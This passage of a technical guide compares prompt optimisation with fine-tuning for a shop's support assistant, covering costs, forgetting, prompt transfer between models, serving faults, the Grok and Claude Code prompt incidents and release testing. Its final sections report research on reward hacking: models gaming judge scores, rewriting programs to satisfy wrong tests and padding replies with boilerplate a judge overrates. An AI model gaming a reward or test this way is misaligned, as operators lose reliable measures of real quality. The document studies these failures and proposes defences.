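Tuning a text prompt requires only an ordinary API, while tuning soft prompts or weights requires more access to the model. Tuning a prompt also usually takes less computing than fine-tuning. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025) compared the prompt optimiser MIPROv2 with fine-tuning by a version of GRPO, on models of about 8 billion parameters. On average, MIPROv2 took 1.4 hours on one H100 graphics card and GRPO took 18.7 hours on two, or about 27 times as many card-hours.

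Either approach can be cheaper per call, depending on traffic. If a provider charged $2 per million input tokens, a 900-token prompt on 500 tickets a day would cost about $330 a year. Renting a graphics card continuously at $2 an hour to run a fine-tuned model would cost about $17,500 a year. At a hundred times the traffic, the prompt would cost about $33,000 a year, and the savings from removing it could justify a training run.

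To undo a prompt change, the shop restores the old text. If it kept a copy of the old weights, it can undo fine-tuning just as completely by reloading them or detaching the adapter. A prompt is easier to change in part. The shop can delete one sentence about clearance items, though this may also affect other replies. A fine-tuned model has no corresponding group of weights that the shop can simply remove. If the refund limit changes from $50 to $60, the shop can edit one number in the prompt, while a fine-tuned model may need more training.

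A system prompt affects only the requests that include it, while fine-tuned weights affect every request to that copy of the model. If a shop fine-tunes a model to answer support tickets and also uses it to write product descriptions, the descriptions may change too. The shop can limit this by storing the fine-tuning in a separate adapter and loading it only for support tickets.

### What fine-tuning forgets

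When a model trains on new data, it tends to lose some of what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It can also lose its safety training. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reviews evidence that even harmless training data can remove a model's safeguards.

LoRA reduces forgetting but learns the new task less well, according to *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026). *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) finds conflicting evidence on whether LoRA forgets less when a model learns several tasks in sequence.

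How much a model forgets depends heavily on how it is trained. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026), two small models generally forgot most after training on code or mathematics and least after training on music. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also mattered. At the same loss on the new data, methods based on the Muon optimiser caused 1.6 times as much forgetting as the widely used AdamW on one model and 2.1 times as much on the other. The base model matters too. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Watts, Li and colleagues gave a one-billion-parameter model a short extra phase of training designed to make it less sensitive to later weight changes. The model then forgot 31% less when they trained it on mathematics.

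*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to tokens that seldom appear in the new data. Each training step slightly lowers the probability of every token except the correct next one. If a token never appears, these small changes all go in the same direction. The Adam optimiser rescales small gradients into steps of ordinary size, so the numbers that represent the token end up far from their original values. Raising one constant in the Adam formula that updates those numbers removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting across seven settings, without harming performance on the new task.

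A prompt can't cause forgetting in this sense, because removing it restores the original model's behavior. But while the prompt is in place, it can do just as much harm, as the one with trivia about honey and dolphins did. Frozen weights may also help with unfamiliar material. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021), learned soft prompts tended to outperform full fine-tuning on datasets from domains very different from the training data, such as textbook questions.

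Prompt tuning can also be part of fine-tuning. *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) describes a method that aims to reduce forgetting by adapting the training prompt to the model's current state before each new task.

### Tuning the prompt and then the weights

An operator with access to the weights can use both methods. Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, combined them in a procedure called BetterTogether and tested it with three small models on three tasks. Tuning both gave the best result in seven of the nine combinations of model and task. For example, Mistral-7B answered 17.2% of HotPotQA questions correctly without tuning, 22.9% with tuned weights and 33.8% with a tuned prompt. Tuning the prompt, then the weights and then the prompt again raised its accuracy to 37.6%.

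The order of tuning could matter a great deal. In a task that classifies flowers from measurements, Mistral-7B scored 66.7% when the weights were tuned first and 30.7% when the prompt was tuned first, compared with 57.3% when only the prompt was tuned. The test used only 50 flowers, though, and no order was best in every case.

Ziems and colleagues replaced the weight-training step with GRPO, which they adapted to programs that call a model several times. Their software groups equivalent calls from different runs, such as each run's second search query, and gives each call its run's final score as a reward. The table gives average scores over three runs, with MIPROv2 in the prompt column and GRPO applied after MIPROv2 in the last column.

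| Task | Model | No tuning | Prompt | Weights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting bank customers' questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 58.4 | 59.4 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| Sorting bank customers' questions | Qwen3-8B | 64.6 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 69.1 |
| Delegating without leaking personal details | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 86.5 |
| Delegating without leaking personal details | Qwen3-8B | 78.3 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
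| Finding articles to check a claim | Llama-3.1-8B | 59.5 | 63.4 | 60.2 | 68.3 |
| Finding articles to check a claim | Qwen3-8B | 60.6 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Average | | 66.3 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

Tuning both the prompts and the weights gave the best average. Extra computing is unlikely to be the reason, since the prompt step added only about 4% to the card-hours. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, because combined scores on the delegation task varied by four to five points between runs.

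Ziems and colleagues suggest that a better prompt produces better rollouts, which give GRPO more successes to learn from. Llama's results on checking claims fit this explanation, since GRPO raised the score by 0.7 points with the original prompt and 4.9 with the tuned one. But for Qwen on the same task, GRPO raised the score by 10.4 points with the original prompt and only 2.2 with the tuned one, perhaps because the two methods fix some of the same faults.

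An example from the claim-checking task shows how the two methods could overlap. The untuned model wrote its search query as a full question and found none of the three relevant articles. With a tuned prompt, it wrote a short query and found two. After GRPO, it listed the key names and found all three. GRPO had stored this behavior in the weights, but an instruction to search with names and keywords might have had much the same effect.

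The weight-training results also depended on the setup. With a different rollout grouping, another loss function and further tuning, Qwen's claim-checking score rose from 71.0 to 75.3 without a tuned prompt, higher than the 71.5 in the combined column.

### Moving a prompt into the weights

Prompt distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. If $z$ is the prompt, the training minimises

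$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q_0(\cdot\mid z,x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

the average divergence between the original model with the prompt and the new model without it. If this reached zero for every possible ticket, the weights would reproduce the prompt's effect exactly.

The weight-training step in BetterTogether includes a version of this. The software runs the model with its tuned prompt, keeps the runs that end in a correct answer, replaces the tuned prompt with a plain one in those records, and trains the model on them. Because the failed runs are discarded, the new model isn't trained to copy them. Soylu and colleagues were not trying to do without prompts, however, and several of their best results came from tuning the prompt again after this training.

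For the shop, distillation would save the cost of sending a long system prompt with every ticket. But if no training ticket concerns a clearance item, the new model may not learn the rule about clearance refunds, and it might promise a refund to the next customer who returns one.

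## Whether tuned prompts and settings keep working

A tuned prompt can also work badly for the shop even if it still contains the clearance rule. The optimiser tested the prompt on certain tickets, with one version of the task model and one group of settings, and any of these can change after release.

### New inputs

The smallest change a tuned prompt can face is a new set of questions of the same kind. Giummarra and colleagues ran the optimiser SkillOpt with Qwen3.8-27B on HotpotQA, and it accepted one edit out of 20. That edit raised the score from 62.0 to 77.6 on the 100 questions used for selection. On 500 new questions, the edited instructions scored 78.9, lower than the plain one-line prompt's 82.2.

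A gain of 15.6 points is unlikely to be luck. If the one-line prompt earns about 82 on new questions, SkillOpt's starting score of 62 on 100 similar questions is far too low to be chance, so something in its own starting text or test procedure probably lowered the score. The accepted edit may mostly have fixed that problem, which the one-line prompt never had.

GEPA's gains on MATH-500 carried over to new problems with both models. But an operator who runs an optimiser once sees only one of its possible results. When Giummarra and colleagues repeated the whole procedure for Qwen, three of the four optimised texts differed from those in the first run. SkillOpt's instructions for HotpotQA scored 81.8 in the first run, almost level with the one-line prompt, and 78.9 in the second.

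The losses can be much larger when the new inputs come from another source. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, used GEPA to tune a prompt for Llama-3.1-70B on one collection of programming tasks, then tested it on HumanEval. Llama solved 36.0% of the problems with that prompt and 68.7% with a prompt written for GPT-4o and used without adaptation. Even when MIPROv2 tuned a prompt for o4-mini on 50 questions from the test benchmark itself, accuracy on the MBPP programming tasks fell from 79.1% to 16.0%. A drop that large seems more likely to come from code that the test software couldn't run than from worse programming.

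### Changed wording and layout

Older models were sensitive to the form of a prompt. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) collects results from 2024, when reformatting a test without changing its meaning could move a model by up to eight places on a leaderboard. How well a format worked on one model also only weakly predicted how well it worked on another. In *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (2025), which used 15 paraphrases of each prompt, small and lightly trained models varied most, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and another instruction-trained model stayed fairly consistent. All of those models are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

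The shop can run a small test to measure how much its gain depends on the prompt's layout. It writes ten variants of the tuned prompt that keep the same instructions but change the layout, for example with paragraphs in place of bullet points or with different headings, and scores each on the same tickets. Suppose the original prompt resolves 70% of tickets, the tuned prompt 74% and the variants 71% on average. Three of the four points gained then depend on the exact layout, and a colleague who tidies the file could lose them without noticing.

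### Moving a prompt to another model

Sooner or later the shop will want a newer or cheaper model. Wang and colleagues define the transfer gap from an old model $M_s$ to a new one $M_t$ as

$$\Delta(M_s\to M_t)=A(M_t,p^*_{M_s})-A(M_t,p^*_{M_t}),$$

where $A(M,p)$ is the accuracy of model $M$ with prompt $p$, and $p^*_M$ is the best prompt for $M$. A negative gap means that the old prompt does worse on the new model than a prompt tuned for it would.

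On HumanEval, the best prompt for GPT-5 scored 99.4% with that model but 68.7% with Llama-3.1-70B, about 11 points below the Llama model's own best prompt (79.5%). With GPT-5, the Llama model's best prompt scored 2.4 points below GPT-5's own, a difference of four of the benchmark's 164 problems.

Part of the larger gap may be the difference between a default prompt and a tuned one, which would exist even if the shop never changed models. Wang and colleagues give the same 68.7% for GPT-4o's prompt on Llama, and they write elsewhere that GPT-4o's prompt "can also be viewed as a default prompt".

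Their method, PromptBridge, adapts a prompt without any test results on the task in question:

1. On a set of practice programming tasks, a reflective search finds a good prompt for the old model and another for the new one.
2. GPT-5 reads these pairs and describes in words how the new model's prompts differ.
3. For each further task, GPT-5 uses the description to rewrite the old model's prompt.

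The table shows the average percentage accuracy on five programming benchmarks, calculated from the published scores. The old model, GPT-4o, averaged 45.1%. The competing methods are GEPA and the GPT-5 Optimizer, a tool for improving and migrating prompts.

| New model | Old prompt, unchanged | GPT-5 Optimizer | GEPA | PromptBridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 63.5 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 69.0 |
| o4-mini | 65.1 | 67.8 | 69.5 | 70.7 |
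| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.2 | 40.6 | 22.6 | 42.6 |

PromptBridge added about five and a half points for each model. Switching from GPT-4o to o3 with the prompt unchanged added 18 points, so a team that upgrades and sees its scores rise may not suspect that a better prompt would raise them further.

The gains of 27% on SWE-bench and 39% on Terminal-Bench, two tests of coding agents, are relative. For a model that solves 20% of tasks, a relative gain of 39% is about eight percentage points. Rewriting a prompt for a new model can also lower performance. When Wang and colleagues moved only the planning agent in a four-agent system to Llama, the system solved 92.1% of HumanEval with the old prompt and 87.2% with the adapted one.

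Nobody knows the best prompt for a model, so every measured gap depends on how good the search was. On o4-mini, the prompts that the team's search found specifically for that model averaged 68.0%, while prompts rewritten from GPT-4o's averaged 70.7%.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested more models on one task, deciding whether a statement follows from a passage. It used GEPA to tune a system prompt for each of 11 models, then ran every model with the other ten prompts on 400 examples. Borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4% from the receiving model's own baseline, so a typical transfer did little damage but lost whatever the tuning had gained. Transfer also depended on direction, so a prompt tuned for model A may work on model B even if B's prompt fails on A.

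Changing the model had a similarly modest effect on rule-following in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), which moved the same saved agent state among three models. Compliance after pressure was 97.1% with Gemma, 94.5% with DeepSeek and 93.8% with GLM. Gemma's differences from the other two were statistically significant, but the difference between DeepSeek and GLM was not. The saved state also affected Gemma's behavior the most, while GLM behaved much the same with or without it.

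Some tuned prompts transfer to other models. RLPrompt's strings often did, and the best prompt that Gao and colleagues tuned on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also helped a 30-billion-parameter model in the same family. But a team can't tell in advance whether its prompt will transfer, so it has to test again after each change of model. Those tests should include the old untuned prompt, because the tuned one may no longer beat it.

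### When a setting changes

The best prompt can depend on the level of reasoning effort. Suppose prompt A resolves 70% of a shop's support tickets at low effort and 74% at high effort, while prompt B resolves 66% and 78%. The shop picks B with high effort. If its software leaves out the effort setting and the shop switches to a new model that defaults to low effort, the rate falls to 66%, below the 70% it would have had with A.

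The cap on length can matter just as much. On 12 of the MATH-500 problems that DeepSeek solved only with GEPA's prompt, it had run out of tokens with the original prompt. With a higher limit, it might have finished those answers, and if all 12 were right, GEPA's net advantage would shrink from 14 answers to two.

### Why identical calls give different replies

Replies vary at higher temperatures because of random sampling. But a hosted model often gives different replies to the same request even at a temperature of 0, which involves no random sampling.

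One cause is rounding. Computers round to a limited number of digits after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. Adding 4 + 4 first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the chips split up and order their sums. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost tied tokens ranks first. Every later token depends on the one chosen, so two replies to the same prompt can differ from that point on.

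Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a more serious case. In December 2024, the company found that its software for Google's TPU chips, one of three kinds of hardware that Claude runs on, occasionally dropped the most probable token at a temperature of 0. Some operations used a 16-bit number format and others a 32-bit one, so they could produce different results for which token was most probable. In the 16-bit format, numbers between 0.25 and 0.5 are about 0.002 apart, so probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008 round to the same value. The 32-bit format keeps them distinct.

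Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a different fault in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. The method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Two other faults overlapped with this one. From 5 August, Anthropic's routing software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and, after a routine change to how the company spread its traffic, 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a much worse experience than average. From 25 August, a configuration error on the TPU servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies.

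Users noticed the problem first. Anthropic's evaluations missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and early complaints looked like ordinary variation in feedback. The company corrected the routing and rolled back the other two changes in September. It then switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens and said that a few customers might benefit from retuning top-p.

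No customer had changed a prompt or chosen a new model in any of these cases. An operator can avoid most of the variation by running the model alone on its own machine. Giummarra and colleagues served Qwen locally, one request at a time, at a temperature of 0. When GEPA returned the HotpotQA prompt unchanged, the two sets of 500 replies were identical.

### What this does to a measured gain

Suppose the shop replays 200 old tickets and a colleague scores the replies. The assistant always gets 120 of them right, always gets 40 wrong, and gets each of the other 40 right half the time. Its true score is 70%. If the shop runs the same prompt twice, the two scores typically differ by 2.2 points, and they differ by at least two points about 43% of the time. An optimiser that runs each prompt once could easily report such a difference as an improvement.

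The shop can see this by running the old prompt twice and comparing the results before testing a new one. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) used a similar design, sending each request 20 or 30 times at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Averaging ten replies per ticket would reduce the typical difference from 2.2 points to 0.7, but the shop still wouldn't know whether those 200 tickets represent next month's.

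The timing of the tests matters too. In the two runs by Giummarra and colleagues, the same one-line prompt scored 80.4% and 82.8% on MATH-500. The first run had 40 failed calls and the second had one, and failed calls count as wrong answers. If a team tested its old prompt when many calls were failing and its new one when few were, it would credit the new prompt with the difference. Alternating the two prompts throughout the test, or assigning them at random, avoids this problem.

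### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Several companies have described what happened when a change to a live product's prompts or settings went wrong. People chose all of these changes without a learning algorithm, but the cases are relevant because an optimiser edits the same kinds of text and settings.

On 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a widely disputed claim, in unrelated conversations. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, it raised the claim when a user asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary.

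Users and journalists spotted the replies, which stopped within a few hours. xAI said the prompt edit had bypassed its normal review. It promised stricter checks and a 24-hour monitoring team, and began publishing Grok's system prompts. This one edit had wide effects, but xAI did not disclose its wording at the time, so the episode doesn't show how small the change was.

In the second incident, in July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said an update to other code at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had reactivated discontinued instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

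To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changed. Its statement, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), lists three lines. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending politically correct people. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Either of the last two could appear in any consumer chatbot's prompt, but according to The Decoder, the three together led Grok to mirror posts even when they were extremist.

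Accounts differ on which text mattered. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) points to a change in the published prompt over the 4 July weekend, which instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes another new instruction, to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. xAI's account, which rests on its own tests, is compatible with this explanation, since the published lines and the discontinued ones could have worked together.

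Outside evidence also suggests that the prompt had a large effect. The Decoder reports that The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using system prompts from different dates. When asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer with the May prompt but took a position with the July one.

The incident also affected later replies through web search. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI responded by editing the prompt again, according to its statement in Willison. The shop's assistant could be affected in the same way through its help-centre search, since a new article can change its replies while the prompt and settings stay the same.

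### Three changes to Claude Code

The faults in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, were less dramatic and more like those an optimiser might introduce. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from spring 2026 to three separate changes.

| Date | Change | Effect | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium, to shorten long waits | Users found the assistant less intelligent | Old default restored on 7 April |
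| 26 March | Old reasoning cleared once from sessions idle for over an hour | A bug cleared it on every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive | Bug fixed on 10 April |
| 16 April | System prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100 | One evaluation fell by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Instruction removed on 20 April |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first did not reproduce the problems in staff use or evaluations.

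The length limit is the best evidence about prompts. This two-sentence instruction about style made a programming assistant worse at programming, even though it had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the damage only by removing lines from the prompt one by one and running a broader set of evaluations. The drop was modest, at 3% on one evaluation, and the company says the instruction did harm in combination with other prompt changes.

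The change in effort shows how much a default matters. Anthropic's tests had found that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, which seemed a reasonable tradeoff. After the complaints, Anthropic added notices telling users how to raise the effort, but most left it at medium. These changes did not affect developers who called Claude directly through the API.

### Releasing a tuned prompt

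These failures suggest a release procedure for the shop:

1. Pin the exact version of the model and set every generation setting explicitly. Store them with the prompt, the tool definitions and the search settings as one numbered release.
2. Tune the prompt and the settings together. If that costs too much, at least retest the best few prompts at each setting the shop might use.
3. Run a regression suite, a fixed set of tests for behaviour that already worked. It should use tasks that played no part in the tuning, including rare ones such as clearance returns.
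4. Give the new release to a small share of customers, while the rest stay on the old one.
5. Monitor both groups over the same days.
6. If the new release does worse, switch everyone back to the old one as a whole.

*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* separates what a prompt must achieve, such as respecting the refund limit, from the form its output must take, such as a refund request that the shop's software can read. This distinction is a useful way to organise the suite. A new model often still achieves the goal but gets the form wrong.

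Anthropic now runs a broad suite of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and it continues to test prompts line by line. However, removing one line at a time can miss the cause of a fault. If either of two lines is enough to cause it, the fault will remain until testers remove both.

Releasing a new prompt to a small share of traffic limits the damage, but a moderate problem then takes time to detect. If the new prompt gets 5% of 500 daily tickets, it handles 25 a day. With the error rates of the earlier A/B test, the shop would need about 200 tickets, or eight days, to detect a fall from 70% to 60%. Detecting a fall to 40% would take only about 22 tickets. The shop's normal score also arrives a week late, so it needs faster signals, such as unreadable refund requests or calls for a human colleague. Anthropic added a similar check for unexpected characters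 after the 2025 faults.

Rare failures can still go undetected. If none of the 200 tickets contains a wrongly promised refund, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. After full release, that would mean seven or eight wrong promises a day.

Pinning a model version doesn't prevent every change, because providers eventually retire old versions, and the serving faults of August 2025 affected models whose names had not changed. The shop can run a small set of fixed tickets every day to catch such changes. It should also log the complete text that reaches the model, because the instructions that returned to Grok in July came from other code. A rollback should apply to new conversations first, because some models can reject a conversation whose system prompt has changed partway through.

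The shop can also use a prompt policy to look for failures before release. The policy writes customer messages instead of system prompts and receives a reward whenever the assistant breaks a rule. It needs an incentive for variety, or it will keep exploiting the first weakness it finds. Because the scorer can be wrong, a colleague should check each reported failure and add the genuine ones to the regression suite.

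## How tuned prompts exploit a flawed reward

A regression suite can catch a prompt that scores badly, but a prompt can also score well and make the product worse. The shop's score counts a ticket as resolved when the customer gives up, so a system prompt that wears customers down could get a high reward. Researchers call this reward hacking: raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors instead of doing the task better. Much of the research concerns models whose weights change during training, but reward hacking requires only a flawed score and some way to change the output.

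### Hacking within one conversation

Early evidence comes from the 2024 paper *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, in which Alexander Pan and colleagues had a model repeatedly revise tweets to increase engagement, with simulated people as judges. The tweets also became more toxic. The hacking is "in-context" because only the text given to the model changes.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan et al., 2024) compared a model's scores with people's. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, served as both author and judge. The judge scored a college application essay from 1 to 10 and gave advice, and the author then revised the essay. This cycle ran five times for each of 23 essays. Three human raters then graded each version using the judge's rubric, and no rater saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

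With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters began with similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the raters', which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only part of the rubric on which both sets of scores kept improving. A second copy of the judge, given one essay at a time without the conversation, stayed close to the human scores. The inflation therefore came from the repeated exchange and not simply from using a model as the judge.

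Whether the author and judge shared the same history mattered more than how long that history was. When both saw the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the raters'. When they saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Jane Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. An operator can therefore reduce the problem by giving each finished reply to a judge that has not seen the earlier rounds. This would not remove any bias the judge already had, and the evidence comes from a small set of essays and two old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with a smaller gap for GPT-4.

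### Wrong tests and remembered successes

Newer models still follow bad feedback. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models programming problems in which the answers to two visible tests were swapped. After each attempt, the model saw one test that its program had failed and could revise the program. Hidden tests with correct answers measured the program's real quality.

All six models became less accurate over the rounds, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Claude improved steadily when all the tests were right but kept getting worse with the swapped answers. GPT-5 tended to change its program back and forth to satisfy whichever test it had just seen. Most models seldom wrote the wrong answer directly into the program. More often, they reinterpreted the problem and solved a different one, which is harder to spot in a code review.

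Training can reduce this kind of hacking. Ordinary reinforcement learning had raised the number of hacking errors by a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters from 229 to 855, but adding examples of wrong feedback to the training data cut the number to 85. After eight revisions under misleading tests, the model solved 50.5% of the problems, compared with 41.4% without the added examples. It did slightly worse on a separate benchmark with correct tests, apparently because it had become less likely to act on feedback. This method also requires access to the model's weights.

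Reward hacking is common when agents repeatedly revise code to raise a score. An earlier study reprinted in *SpecBench* (2026) found that 73.8% of optimisations on a benchmark of graphics-card code, and 46.8% on a benchmark of algorithm problems, improved the proxy without improving performance on the real task.

An exploit in one conversation affects one customer, but stored text can carry it into later conversations. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) gives the example of a customer-service agent that learns from its memory of past cases to offer refunds nobody asked for. In tests of this problem, none of the models behaved unsafely without the memory. An exploit in a system prompt affects even more conversations, because the prompt is used for every ticket.

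### The proxy gap

Let $R(x,y)$ be the true quality of reply $y$ to ticket $x$, and $\hat R(x,y)$ the score that the optimiser receives. For a tuned assistant $\pi$, write $J(\pi)$ for the average of $R$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ for the average of $\hat R$. In the theoretical framework mentioned earlier, Wahi defines the proxy gap as

$$g(\pi)=\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi).$$

A judge that scores every reply 0.1 too high still ranks the replies correctly, so the gap isn't harmful in itself. It becomes dangerous if it grows during tuning because the optimiser favours replies that the judge overrates.

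Behavioural divergence limits how much the gap can grow. Suppose the judge's error, $\hat R-R$, always lies within an interval of width $M$. When probability moves from some replies to others, the average error can change by at most $M$ times the share of probability that moves. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality says that this share is at most $\sqrt{d/2}$, where $d$ is the divergence from the original assistant $\pi_0$. Therefore

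$$|g(\pi)-g(\pi_0)|\le M\sqrt{d/2}.$$

If both rewards run from 0 to 1, $M$ is at most 2, and with a divergence of 0.02 the gap can change by at most 0.2. The formula gives no useful limit once $d$ reaches 2, because the average error can never change by more than $M$. In the earlier example, the instruction "Reply only in French" produced a divergence of at least 13.6, which is well above that threshold.

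The bound is more useful for best-of-$n$ selection, in which the assistant drafts $n$ replies and sends the one with the highest score. Its divergence from the original assistant is at most

$$\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With four drafts, the limit is 0.64, so the gap can change by at most $0.56M$. With 20 drafts, the limit exceeds 2 and no longer guarantees anything about the gap. Capping a prompt's length gives no comparable limit, as the French example showed.

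A larger divergence does not always mean more hacking. Wahi shows this with three possible replies, each with probability 1/3. All three are worthless, but the judge wrongly gives the second a score of 1.

| Available behaviour | Probabilities of the three replies | Divergence from the original | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Far alternative | 0.700, 0.150, 0.150 | 0.280 | 0.150 |
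| Near alternative | 0.333, 0.400, 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.400 |

If an optimiser can choose between the original and the far alternative, the gap is at most the original's 0.333. With the near alternative, the gap can reach 0.400, even though the optimiser moves only about a twentieth as far. The size of the gap depends on whether the change moves probability towards the judge's mistake.

The framework implies that if fine-tuning can reproduce everything a set of prompts can do, its worst possible gap is at least as large as that of the prompts. A real training run may never reach that worst case, though.

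### Two flawed scores for the same five replies

Wahi also works through a case with five possible replies, so the results can be calculated exactly without running a language model. The original assistant's average true reward is 0.3085. Score A overrates two rare replies, D and E, while score B overrates the most common reply, A.

A formula with one adjustable number, $t$, stands in for the prompt. It changes the probability of reply $i$ from $p_i$ to a value proportional to $p_i e^{tf_i}$, where $f$ is −1, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 for the five replies. A positive $t$ shifts probability towards the replies at the bottom of the table, and a negative $t$ shifts it towards reply A. The optimiser can set $t$ anywhere between −2 and 2. It ends at 2 under score A and at −2 under score B. The last two columns are calculated from the formula.

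| Reply | Original probability | True reward | Score A | Score B | Probability after tuning on A | Probability after tuning on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 2.7% | 91.9% |
| B | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 11.9% | 7.5% |
| C | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 46.8% | 0.5% |
| D | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 27.8% | under 0.1% |
| E | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 10.8% | under 0.1% |

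Under score A, the average score rises from 0.300 to 0.792 and the true reward nearly doubles to 0.603. Score A is wrong about D and E, but the formula can't favour them without also favouring C, the best reply. Under score B, the average score rises from 0.751 to 0.870, which looks like a modest success, but the true reward falls to about 0.042.

The harmful change is also smaller, with a divergence from the original of 0.44, compared with 1.22 for the helpful one. Under score B, the gap can grow by at most 0.44, and it grows by 0.39. Under score A, it can grow by at most 0.78, but it grows by only 0.20.

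Methods with more freedom can do worse than the prompt under score A. Best-of-$n$ selection reaches a true reward of 0.680 with eight drafts, then falls towards 0.100 as drafts are added, because one of them is more likely to be E. An idealised version of weight training peaks at about 0.666 and ends at 0.398. Stopping early would help both methods if the operator had an independent measure to show when to stop. It doesn't help under score B, because both methods get worse from the start.

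The example proves that a limited range of prompts offers no general protection. It can't show how often real prompts behave like either column, since Wahi chose the formula and the flaws to make the point. In practice, weight training may find more exploits. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tested how well models find strategies that obey the letter of a regulation but defeat its purpose. Models trained with reinforcement learning outperformed a search without weight training on the same rollout budget, but a result from one setting doesn't establish a general ranking of the two methods.

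### A judge that rewards vocabulary

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running prompt optimisers against real judges, mostly on contract review. In one task, a language model judged whether the assistant's explanation of a problem matched a human reviewer's. The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms, and the optimiser changed the prompt so that the assistant wrapped every explanation in boilerplate containing them. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the assistant's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

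This case is self-reported and comes from single runs on small sets of cases. The test sets with this kind of judge had at most 19 cases each. At that size, 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, while 80.0% requires the number of graded explanations to be a multiple of five. Unless Wahi pooled several sets, the judge must have graded a different number of explanations before and after the change. The jump is still too large to dismiss, and the unchanged precision identifies it as hacking.

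The usual remedy is to use several judges, so that a phrase overrated by only one of them raises the reward less. Suppose each of three judges has a 20% chance of passing a bad explanation. If their errors are independent, a majority passes it about 10% of the time. If all three make the same errors because they overrate the same boilerplate, the figure stays at 20%, and optimisation will favour exactly those shared errors. Adding a different kind of measurement, such as precision here, is safer.

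Improving the judge is difficult. In a separate task, rating code quality, four rounds of changes to the judge's instructions brought no lasting gain in agreement with the reference scores. Agreement then rose from 42.6% to 51.9% when the judge had to give its reasons before its score, but this was only 5.6 points above the 46.3% reached with the original instructions. Another model had produced the reference scores for 39 of the 54 code directories.

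### When the labels or the software are wrong

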